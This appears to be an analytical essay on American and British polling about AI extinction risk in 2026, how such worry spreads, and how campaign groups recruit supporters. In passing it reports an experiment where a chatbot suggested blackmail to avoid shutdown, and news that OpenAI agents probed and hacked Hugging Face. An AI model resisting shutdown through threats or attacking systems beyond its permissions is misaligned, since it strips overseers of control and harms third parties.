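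### Likely, but not important

The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered American voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In the poll, 27 percent thought extinction by AI likely, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. According to Jain, 25 percent thought extinction likely and did not rank AI among their top two issues. By subtraction, about 2 percent thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two, about 4 percent ranked AI in their top two without thinking extinction likely, and about 69 percent did neither.

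| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought extinction by AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Did not | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7 percent (2 in 27) of voters who thought AI was likely to end humanity ranked it among their top two issues, compared with about 5 percent (4 in 73) of other voters. Thinking extinction likely therefore had little connection with ranking AI as a major issue. But the published figures are rounded, and the true share among those who thought extinction likely could be anywhere from 4 to 11 percent, so a moderate connection is possible.

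About two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI highly as an issue did not think extinction was likely. They were presumably thinking of jobs, prices or something else. Blue Rose Research found that 79 percent of Americans worried that the government had no plan for the displacement of entire industries. AI could therefore rise in importance in the polls without any growth in concern about advanced AI.

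Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argue that the danger remains theoretical until voters see its effects in their own lives. Jain compares this to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. The Argument's own data give this some support. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

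People tend to see AI as a greater risk to others than to themselves. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. About 49 percent considered AI very or extremely risky for society, 35 percent for the average American and 24 percent for themselves. Extinction would kill the respondents too, so those who saw less risk to themselves than to society either had other risks in mind or hadn't applied the danger to themselves. The first is likely, because the survey introduced AI with examples such as self-driving cars and music recommendations.

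Timing could also explain much of the gap. In the 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, more than twice as many people expected extinction within 50 years as within 10. A voter who expects a catastrophe in 2070 can reasonably put this year's problems first. Others may think politicians can do nothing about AI, and so leave it off a list of political issues even if it frightens them.

AI also competes with other issues for voters' concern. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in Blue Rose Research's polling, although it had risen faster than any other over the past year. Among people who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement, the most common objection, given by 36 percent, was that other priorities mattered more, most often climate change. A person can raise this objection and still accept that the risk is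 real.

People tend to worry little about AI in daily life, even when they agree that it is dangerous. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults. On a scale from −3 to +3, their average agreement with a statement that AI poses significant danger was 1.2. Yet 37 percent said they worried only a little in their daily lives about AI's effects, and 19 percent said they did not worry at all.

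### Where people say they hear about AI

The fullest survey of sources comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults for the institute in the fall of 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) lists social media, traditional news media and science communicators as the leading sources of information on AI. For guidance on AI safety, people most trusted AI researchers at universities, and one in five trusted nobody. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 69 percent named researchers (at universities or nonprofits) or international bodies among the sources they would trust most.

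The public relations firm Edelman got a different result when it surveyed about 1,000 people in each of five countries in October 2025. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) reports whom they trusted to tell the truth about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. In the United States, 71 percent trusted friends and family, 53 percent scientists or AI researchers, 27 percent chief executives and 24 percent government leaders. Britons trusted friends and family just as much, and 60 percent trusted scientists. In Brazil, slightly more people trusted scientists than friends and family.

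The two surveys are compatible, because people can trust a friend to be honest about AI without expecting the friend to be an expert. If the Londoner's friend tells her that AI could kill everyone, she will probably believe that the friend means it, but she may still look for a researcher who agrees.

Edelman's question comes closest to covering whether people discuss AI with friends and family, but it measures trust, not whether those conversations happen. A Pew poll on breaking news in general suggests that few people go to friends for facts. Mediaite's *New Poll Suggests Americans Are Shunning AI as a Breaking News Source* reports that 36 percent of adults turn first to a preferred news organization, 28 percent to a search engine, 19 percent to social media and 5 percent to family, friends or acquaintances. These figures cover only people who look for news, so they miss what people hear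 from friends without looking, such as a mention of Hubinger's warning at dinner.

### Why a named source may not have changed anyone's mind

Someone who names social media as a source of information about AI may have learned how to use a chatbot there but nothing about extinction. The source categories also overlap. If a friend posts a television clip of a scientist's warning on Facebook, a viewer could truthfully name a friend, social media, the news or a science communicator as the source. Annenberg's question about how much people have "heard, read, or seen" about AI does not separate these sources.

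People also choose sources that suit them. Bryson Gillette tested respondents' knowledge of what AI can do and divided them into three groups. The best-informed group relied most on science communicators and traditional news, and 79 percent of its members considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. The least-informed group relied on social media and traditional news, and 48 percent of its members held that view. Science communicators may have taught the first group about the danger, or people curious about AI may be more likely both to follow science communicators and to think about the risks. The survey can't separate these explanations. Similarly, supporters of developing superhuman AI under current conditions were more likely than others to get information from AI companies, and 22 percent of them worked in technology, where such information is hard to avoid.

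The sources people trust are also a poor guide to what influences them. Among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects, 30 percent trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, compared with 20 percent of all adults. Perhaps distrust made them worry, or perhaps they stopped trusting experts after they became worried. Either way, a list of trusted sources would miss whatever changed these people's minds.

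People's memory of what they have heard is also unreliable. Annenberg asked the same people in early 2026 and again that summer how much they had heard about AI, and the correlation between the two answers was only 0.56. People find it hard to estimate how much they have heard, and harder to say which friend or article first made them worry. The Wisconsin students, for example, never noticed their roommates' influence.

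## Opinion before and after the warnings of September 2026

People are poor at remembering what first made them worry about AI, but the timing of a change in opinion may offer a clue. A news story that everyone sees on the same day should make worry jump, while worry that passes between friends should usually build gradually, though it can also rise suddenly. To see either pattern, pollsters have to repeat a question in the same words, because changing the wording can shift the result more than most events do. Few have done so for long. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* describes most surveys of opinion on AI as snapshots.

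### The jump of 2023

Pew Research Center has asked about concern and excitement over AI in daily life every year since 2021. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results by age. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
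| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Nearly all of the national rise came between the surveys of 2022 and 2023, when concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. People's friends tend to be about their own age, so worry that spread mainly through friends would probably have reached some age groups earlier than others. A similar rise at every age fits a cause that reached everyone at about the same time. That cause could have been the news, since researchers and executives publicly called for a pause in AI development in early 2023 and then warned of extinction. It could also have been ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022 and which was good enough to unnerve some people who tried it, whatever they heard from the news or friends.

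A yearly survey can't show how fast the change was. In the word-of-mouth example of the Bass model, adoption climbs from 6 to 97 percent in 20 weeks, which a yearly survey would record as a single jump. The years after 2023 are harder to explain by word of mouth. Half the country was already more concerned than excited, so almost everyone else must have had concerned friends, yet the concerned share stayed between 50 and 52 percent. Either friends had persuaded everyone they could within a few months, or they were not passing on much concern.

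While overall concern held steady between 2024 and 2026, it rose by 16 points among adults under 30 and fell by 9 among those aged 50 to 64. The rise among young adults is the most gradual in the series and the most likely to reflect influence between friends. But Pew's question doesn't show what people are concerned about. Over the same two years, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent, so much of their concern may be about work.

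### Worry can fall again

In the Bass model, nobody who adopts something ever gives it up, but opinion on AI has moved in both directions. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40 percent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026, before the September warnings. Pew's figure hardly moved between 2023 and 2025, while Gallup's fell by 9 points, even though both pollsters kept their wording constant. They agree that opinion changed among young adults. In Gallup's surveys, 27 percent of adults under 30 saw more harm than good in 2024, 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026.

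YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans whether they are concerned about AI ending the human race, a question much closer to concern about advanced AI. The share who said yes was 46 percent in April 2023, 43 percent that November (YouGov, 2023), 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent in June 2025. After two years of news about AI, the share was slightly lower than at the start.

The rise of 6 points in the spring of 2025 could almost be chance. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll was as precise, the margin for the difference between them is

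√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

In the same two polls, the share of people who were *very* concerned rose by 5 points between March and June for each of four other possible effects of AI: dependence on technology, loss of human creativity, deepfakes and less contact between people. If arguments about extinction had been spreading, concern about extinction should have risen more than the others. A general rise in negative feeling about AI, or a more pessimistic sample, explains the pattern better.

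YouGov also found that the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society badly rose 13 points in six months, from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025, with readings of 40 and 41 percent in between. No single warning in that period was as prominent as those of September 2026. Because opinion can move this much in ordinary months, a 5-point rise after one week's news may not be due to that news.

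Another weakness of the extinction question is that it mixes how likely people think extinction is with how much it worries them, as a commenter points out in *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Suppose the Londoner has always put the chance of extinction at 5 percent. If Hubinger's post makes her find that chance frightening, her answer may change from "not very concerned" to "somewhat concerned" even though her estimate is still 5 percent.

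### Liberals moved and conservatives did not

In 2023, 45 percent of American conservatives and 42 percent of liberals were concerned that AI would end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, puts the figures at 44 percent for conservatives and 61 percent for liberals. The interviews may have taken place before or after that month's warnings, so the comparison shows how opinion changed over three years but not whether the warnings affected it.

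Much of the change probably came in the second half of that period. The national figure was the same in June 2025 as in November 2023, so liberals can't have become much more worried by then unless other people had become less so. Some of the gap existed before September 2026. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that in March 2026, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. People who had worked in the technology industry were about as concerned as everyone else, at 43 percent.

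A split by political group rules out a single message that reached everyone and moved them all equally, but it is weak evidence about whether the message came from the news or from friends. Liberals and conservatives follow different outlets, so a wave of coverage could reach mostly one side. They also tend to have friends who share their politics, so worry spreading among liberal friends might rarely reach conservatives.

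A message can divide liberals and conservatives even when it reaches both in the same way. In Engagious' focus groups, both heard the same script of warnings by heads of AI companies, but it persuaded mainly the liberals. The difference must have come from the listeners, which fits Aiyappa and colleagues' model of linked beliefs. Party leaders may also widen the divide. President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction, while Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities.

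Some of the change may come from people changing their political label. If 42 of 100 liberals are worried about AI and 20 worried moderates start calling themselves liberals, 62 of 120 liberals are then worried. Concern among liberals rises from 42 to 52 percent, although nobody has changed their mind about AI.

Data on people's friends and news habits would be more revealing. If worry spread through friends, it should have risen more among conservatives with many liberal friends than among those with few. If it spread through the news, it should have risen among conservatives who read the same outlets as liberals, regardless of who their friends were. YouGov would have to interview the same people more than once to make either comparison properly, since conservatives who are already worried may seek out liberal friends or newspapers.

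People can also support limits on AI without worrying about catastrophe. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that participants in the first round supported all six policies tested, including a compulsory "kill switch" for AI companies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

### A resignation post and its audience

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026 and explained why in a thread on X, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Coxon accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Within days the post had more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Hubinger then backed Coxon publicly, gave the estimate of more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence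 under human control. The BBC, the *Guardian*, CBS and many other outlets covered the story.

Coxon's thread reached a very large worldwide audience, but its 110 million views represent fewer than 110 million people. X counts a view each time the post appears on a screen, even if the same person has already seen it. Some people saw the thread because someone they follow had shared it, perhaps with a comment. A reader who saw four friends share it also learned that those friends took the warning seriously enough to pass on. View counts don't distinguish these readers from people who came across the thread by accident.

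The warning was not new. Axios lists earlier estimates from people far better known than Hubinger. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, had put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk had put it as high as 20 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had spoken of a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly". Most of the audience had apparently never noticed these estimates. September was different because a researcher had given up a job over the danger, a senior colleague had bluntly agreed, and the story reached people who don't follow AI.

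By the end of the week, several experts had also given warnings. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that most people could die if companies built superintelligence without better ways to control it. People with no worried friends could therefore hear these warnings from experts in a week of news. But readers also had a reason to discount all of the experts together. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and some people thought Hubinger's post was marketing.

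### Polls taken after the warnings

A poll counts as "after" only if its interviews began after the warnings were public, whatever its publication date. Three American polls clearly qualify. In the earliest, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, less than a week after Coxon's post. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent called it almost certain that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one.

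*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports a poll that *The Economist* and YouGov conducted from September 18 to 21. AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 people from September 24 to 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly.

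| Poll and interview dates | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 13–15 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters |
| *The Economist* and YouGov, September 18–21 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |

The parties differ by 10 points on whether AI could destroy humanity, but by more than 20 on how serious its overall risks are and how fast it is developing. Republicans may hesitate to criticize the technology or its pace but still not find the danger absurd. Labow reports that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control.

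None of this establishes that opinion changed, because each figure is a single reading. Comparing Politico's poll with an earlier one from another pollster can suggest a large rise, a small rise or a fall, depending on the figures chosen. In Politico's poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. That is 36 points above the 27 percent of voters who thought extinction by AI likely in the poll that Jain described from the early summer of 2026. It is only 10 points above the 53 percent who thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity in an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, according to SmarterArticles. If only "significant" and "almost certain" count as worry, Politico's figure drops to 37 percent, which is 16 points below YouGov's.

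In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction sincerely believe it, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that only 24 percent of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. If the two samples are comparable, at least a quarter of Americans thought these leaders were sincere about extinction but did not trust them. They may think a chief executive who fears a disaster and keeps building is sincere but reckless.

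Quinnipiac's polls come closest to a true before-and-after comparison. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a phone survey of 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The September release gives 53 percent on the same question. Quinnipiac published the March poll a week after the last interview. If the delay was similar in September, the interviews ended around September 23, two weeks after the warnings, but it isn't certain that they all took place after September 8.

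If they did, the result is evidence against a large effect on this opinion. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3.3 points, so a measured fall of 2 points is compatible with a real rise of nearly 3, but hardly with one of 10. The question is about daily life, though, and people can fear extinction while expecting an AI assistant to make their days easier. The result is more surprising given the earlier trend. The figure climbed from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, and would have reached about 61 percent by September had it kept rising at a point a month. The most publicized warning about AI so far came when this kind of pessimism had apparently stopped growing.

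In the same September release, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. This was the headline figure, but it can't be compared with March, when Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about AI in general and 80 percent said they were. Even someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could agree that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own, even with Coxon and Hubinger in the news.

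CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The publication date alone doesn't establish that the poll measured opinion after the warnings. Quinnipiac's respondents had similar views on pace. Given four options, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. In Politico's poll, which offered a choice between pausing and continuing, 48 percent chose a pause, presumably including some who would have settled for slowing down.

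Two YouGov headlines from that month reported rising worry about AI. One was for its American poll for *The Economist*, and the other was *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. The increase could have happened at any time between the polls being compared. If the earlier poll was a year old, most of the increase may have come before the public had heard of Coxon.

These polls barely measure how important AI is to people compared with other issues. AP-NORC asked respondents how high a priority human control should be within the government's AI policy, but did not ask them to weigh AI against prices or health care. A voter could answer "extremely important" and still base her vote on the cost of groceries.

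### Connecting a change to its cause

To measure the effect of the September warnings, a pollster would need to ask a question shortly before September 8 and repeat it in the same words shortly after. Several earlier polls would also help, because a 4-point rise is stronger evidence of an effect if opinion had been level for a year than if it had been climbing by 2 points a month.

Interviewing the same people again is more precise than drawing a new sample, since each person serves as their own comparison. The Annenberg Public Policy Center is well placed to do this, because the second round of its panel ended on July 19, 2026, seven weeks before Coxon's post. According to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), 93 percent of the people interviewed in the first round took part again. With a margin of about 3.5 points in each round, the margin for a change between two separate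 samples would be 4.9 points. If the same people answered both times, and their answers were as strongly related as Annenberg's were on AI's effect on the country (a correlation of 0.64), it would be roughly

3.5 × √(2 × (1 − 0.64)) ≈ 3.0 points

A panel could therefore detect a change that two ordinary polls would miss.

A poll that was already under way on September 8 could provide a different kind of test. Suppose a firm interviewed 1,000 people in the three days before Coxon's post and another 1,000 in the three days after. Neither group chose its date because of the news, so a difference of more than about 4 points would probably be due to something that happened in between. But people who answer on the first day may differ from those who need reminding, which the firm could check by splitting a poll from an ordinary week in the same way.

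Even a clear jump in concern could not be attributed to Coxon and Hubinger alone. In the same days, newspapers reported that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before hacking it, and Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower development. Asking people which of these stories they had heard would help separate their effects, although those who had heard of Hubinger may already have followed AI more closely. Asking about an unrelated danger, such as nuclear war, would show whether people had become more worried about AI or just more anxious in general.

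To separate the effect of the news from the influence of friends, a pollster would have to know before the warnings whose friends were already worried. If the news worked by itself, people without worried friends should have become more concerned within days. If friends mattered as well, concern should have risen more among people with worried friends and kept rising after the coverage died down. The AP-NORC interviews, the latest with known dates, ended on September 28, less than three weeks after the story broke. Because the effect of the newspaper opinion pieces had halved within ten days, another round of interviews in the winter would measure lasting concern better than any poll taken in September.

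## How people who act on AI risk got involved

Far more people tell pollsters they are worried about AI than have changed jobs, joined a campaign, marched, given money or written to a legislator because of it. There is no list of the people who have acted from which to draw a random sample, so the evidence comes from surveys of communities that many of them belong to and from campaign groups' counts of their own supporters.

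### Hearing about it and getting involved

The best records of how people got involved come from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many people who work on AI risk came through this movement, but its members are an imperfect stand-in for them because others in it care mainly about poverty or animals. Rethink Priorities regularly surveys members and asks both where they first heard of effective altruism and what was important in getting them involved. Someone who read about a group in a newspaper but joined because of a friend would answer the two questions differently.

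In *EA Survey 2022*, respondents most often said they had first heard of effective altruism from a personal contact (22.6 percent), followed by 80,000 Hours (13.5 percent) and a book, article or blog post (13.1 percent). When asked about getting involved, 58 percent cited 80,000 Hours and 44 percent a personal contact. By 2024, the share who had first heard from a personal contact had fallen to 17.9 percent, while the answers about getting involved had barely changed.

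Eighteen percent of respondents first heard about the movement through a personal contact, and 45 percent ticked personal contacts as a factor in getting involved. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the first question allowed only one answer, while on the second people ticked 3.7 factors on average. Personal contacts received about 12 percent of all ticks on the second question, less than their share of first hearings.

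Comparing more and less engaged members is more informative. The table shows what percentage of each group in 2024 called each factor important for getting involved. GiveWell is an organization that recommends charities.

| Factor | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 62 | 56 |
| Personal contact | 61 | 27 |
| Effective altruism group | 41 | 19 |
| Book | 36 | 18 |
| GiveWell | 31 | 38 |
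| Podcast | 23 | 17 |

The two groups differed much less in how they first heard. About 20 percent of the highly engaged and 16 percent of the others first heard from a personal contact. This fits the idea that news and websites can introduce people to a cause while contacts draw them further in. But the highly engaged also cited books twice as often as the others did, and books are mass media. People who have spent years in a movement have also met more of its members, so they have more contacts to credit.

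The way Rethink Priorities finds its respondents affects the results too. In 2024, 18.5 percent came to the survey through 80,000 Hours. Without them, the share who first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours drops from 15.8 to 11.5 percent. Sam Harris's podcast *Making Sense* alone introduced about 69 people to effective altruism, nearly as many as the 71 or so who said a friend had told them, although some who heard from a friend may not have given that detail.

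Surveys closer to AI research have mostly asked about things other than how people got involved. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* covers 61 people linked to an introductory AI safety course. Most planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next, and only two planned to seek funding. The survey did not establish how many carried out these plans. AI researchers are among the people best placed to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but when Vael Gates interviewed nearly 100 of them a few years ago, only 39 percent had heard of it.

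PauseAI campaigns for an international treaty to pause the development of advanced AI. In its *Growth strategy*, the group expects a typical member to hear of it through social media, a newspaper, a podcast or a search engine, then visit its website and fill in a form. However, da Rui and Fournes argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that mass exposure alone does not get people to take a public stance that requires personal sacrifice. Citing Centola's work on complex contagion and McAdam's on Freedom Summer, they want volunteers to recruit people who already trust those volunteers.

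The two accounts are compatible if media coverage leads people to fill in sign-up forms and friends lead them to become committed. PauseAI could hardly have tested this on its own members, because it had no way to track participation until it adopted a tool for emailing politicians, within roughly the past year. Membership is also an imperfect sign of concern about advanced AI. A director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the article, estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances.

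### Universities, fellowships and social circles

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade trying to convince elites at influential institutions, before the public, that AI could threaten human survival. The people they trained found work at AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

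People who act on AI risk got involved mostly through social means. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* lists workshops, competitions, fellowships and social events. Effective altruism groups, many of them at universities, also played a growing role. The share of the movement's members who credited such a group with getting them involved rose from about 10 percent in 2014 to 31 percent in 2024. A student who goes from a reading group to a fellowship, and then to a job, makes several friends at each stage who worry about AI. In models of complex contagion, such close-knit circles should help a demanding behavior spread.

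Fellowships also make it easier to act on concern about AI. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programs that pay a stipend or cover costs, most of which don't require a doctorate. But many had closed applications for the winter by October 2026. A programmer alarmed by the September warnings could have decided within a week to change careers, then found nothing to apply for until the next round. Career changes caused by the news may therefore come months after it.

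This approach can produce a group of people who all agree with each other. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a world that ignores aviation experts and spends nearly all its drone safety money on recent graduates and bloggers who study whether superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into humans. All of them think it likely. If funders mainly support people who already believe in a danger, agreement among those people is weak evidence that the danger is real.

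If five friends who worry about AI all got the argument from the same website, a newcomer who hears it from each of them has only one source. In 2014, 39 percent of the effective altruists surveyed had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk and reasoning. By 2024 the figure was below 10 percent, so newcomers now arrive by more varied routes, though they may still end up reading the same things.

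Defenders can reply that most fields attract people who think the subject matters, and that such a circle also lets people say what they already think. Fournes, who worked in finance, compares people worried about AI to fund managers, who keep their clients if they lose money along with everyone else but not if they lose it alone, so it is safer for them to be wrong when others are too. Da Rui and Fournes say that PauseAI's local groups offer a place where caring about AI risk is ordinary, and that this "both recruits and keeps people".

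The critics describe the same mechanism. People find it easier to admit to worry and harder to admit to doubt in a place where worry is ordinary, especially if their employer and closest friends are all part of it. A survey of those who remain can't measure this pressure, because people who stopped believing have mostly left.

### Paying for an audience

More recently, campaigners have turned to people with large online followings. ControlAI is a British nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence. All the videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and the first months of 2026. According to the Inquirer's article, one video that it paid another creator to make with it drew 1.6 million. An episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

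The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects of this kind and plans to spend $100,000 a month. In Berkeley, the eight-week Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators, some of whom had covered romance novels or climate change. At least 60 percent of what they made during the fellowship had to be about AI's effects on society, a topic that could include jobs or catastrophe.

A creator paid to discuss AI risk need not be convinced of it, so paying one differs from persuading an opinion leader in the two-step flow hypothesis. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind SciShow, said in a statement that he leaned toward thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes other views seriously. His viewers heard the argument from someone they trust who had not adopted the belief. That can raise awareness, but it doesn't give them a friend who is worried about AI.

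Payment can also make one source look like several. If one organization pays three creators to raise the subject in the same month, a viewer may assume that each began to worry separately. Viewers can't always find out about the payments. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports, in an article about election campaigns, that no federal rule requires people to disclose payments for political support on social media, and only a few states do.

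Green responds that he wants viewers to hear a range of opinions. He points to unpaid interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI companies' hype and with one of the writers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some of the funded videos also leave out extinction and explain, for example, how fast AI is improving. This has not satisfied opponents of the campaigners, such as David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, who blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) makes a similar charge about the protests of September 2026.

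Money can explain why a video exists or who printed the T-shirts, but not why someone who watched the video later spent a Saturday marching, unless organizers paid the marchers too. The incentive to exaggerate is a more serious problem. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI risk, told the Berkeley fellows about one that did poorly at first. It covered an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. After Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper, the video reached 10 million views.

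### From views to messages

ControlAI (2026) reports that more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain used its online tools to contact their lawmakers between December 2024 and January 2026. They sent more than 160,000 messages, about five each. The number of people is a better measure of participation than the number of messages, because an American could write to one representative and two senators in a single visit to the website.

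In the same period ControlAI published 14 videos with creators, but it does not say how many of the 30,000 came from them. If all 30,000 came from the two videos with known audiences, which had a total of 3.4 million views, then about one view in 110 led someone to write. The other videos, the press and ControlAI's mailing list presumably brought in people too, which would make the true rate lower. One person can account for several views, so the rate per viewer could be somewhat higher.

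Even if only one viewer in 1,000 sent an email, a video could be worth paying for. At that rate, 1.6 million views would lead 1,600 people to write, more than PauseAI has ever gathered at a protest. Sending a ready-made email takes about a minute, however, and these campaigns have not shown that people who send one go on to do anything more demanding. Fournes calls signatures and newsletter subscriptions the "visible/top layer" and contrasts them with members who bring in their own friends. PauseAI competes with ControlAI for donors, so the contrast is partly a pitch for funding, but the distinction is real.

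Emails seem to have persuaded few politicians. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026), written by two members of a group that works with ControlAI, reports that 125 British parliamentarians had signed the organization's statement on AI risk by May 2026. British subscribers to its mailing list had sent more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten of those signatures, or roughly one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Personal meetings had a far higher success rate. About half of the politicians who attended one and had not already backed the campaign signed afterward. Politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the argument than those who refuse, so this comparison likely overstates the effect of meetings.

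Emails may still matter to politicians who are already persuaded. Da Rui and Fournes describe a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but asked for more public support. But emails compete with many other messages for lawmakers' attention. Neblo (2025), a political scientist who testified to Congress, found that 22 percent of American adults said they had contacted their representative in the past year. That would be well over 50 million people, although some probably misremember, or roughly 2,000 for each of ControlAI's 30,000. Ohio State University's account of the testimony describes congressional offices flooded with digital messages that rarely feel personal.

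Sign-up totals are easy to inflate. Build American AI, a group on the other side of the debate, is funded by a super PAC that the AI industry backs. It announced that more than 500,000 "grassroots" advocates had joined it. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000, or a little over a dollar per name, on online advertisements that asked people for their contact details. The advertisements promised to help America "beat China", and people who signed up may agree with that but have no opinion on AI regulation.

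Campaigners' forecasts need even more caution than their totals. A commenter on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a plan for scaling up ControlAI's work, pointed out that, according to the plan's own footnote, its probabilities came "mostly by gut feeling". ControlAI's counts of messages and signatures are more trustworthy, because its software records the messages and anyone can check the names of politicians who sign in public. The claim about what caused those messages and signatures is less reliable than the counts.

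### After September 2026

The warnings of September 2026 gave campaigners their largest audience yet. Protest attendance is the easiest result to track over time. When the year covered by PauseAI UK's review of its work began, its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. A London march it organized with other groups in February 2026 drew about 300. About 1,000 people came to a PauseAI rally on November 21, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026).

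Attendance tripled in the nine months to November, but the warnings aren't needed to explain this because it was already growing quickly. It had risen at least sixfold in about a year before them, and growth at that pace from February would have produced a crowd of about 1,150 in November. This trend is very rough, since it rests on three rounded figures that come largely from the organizers. The warnings may still have had an effect, because without them growth might have slowed and the rally might have drawn 500.

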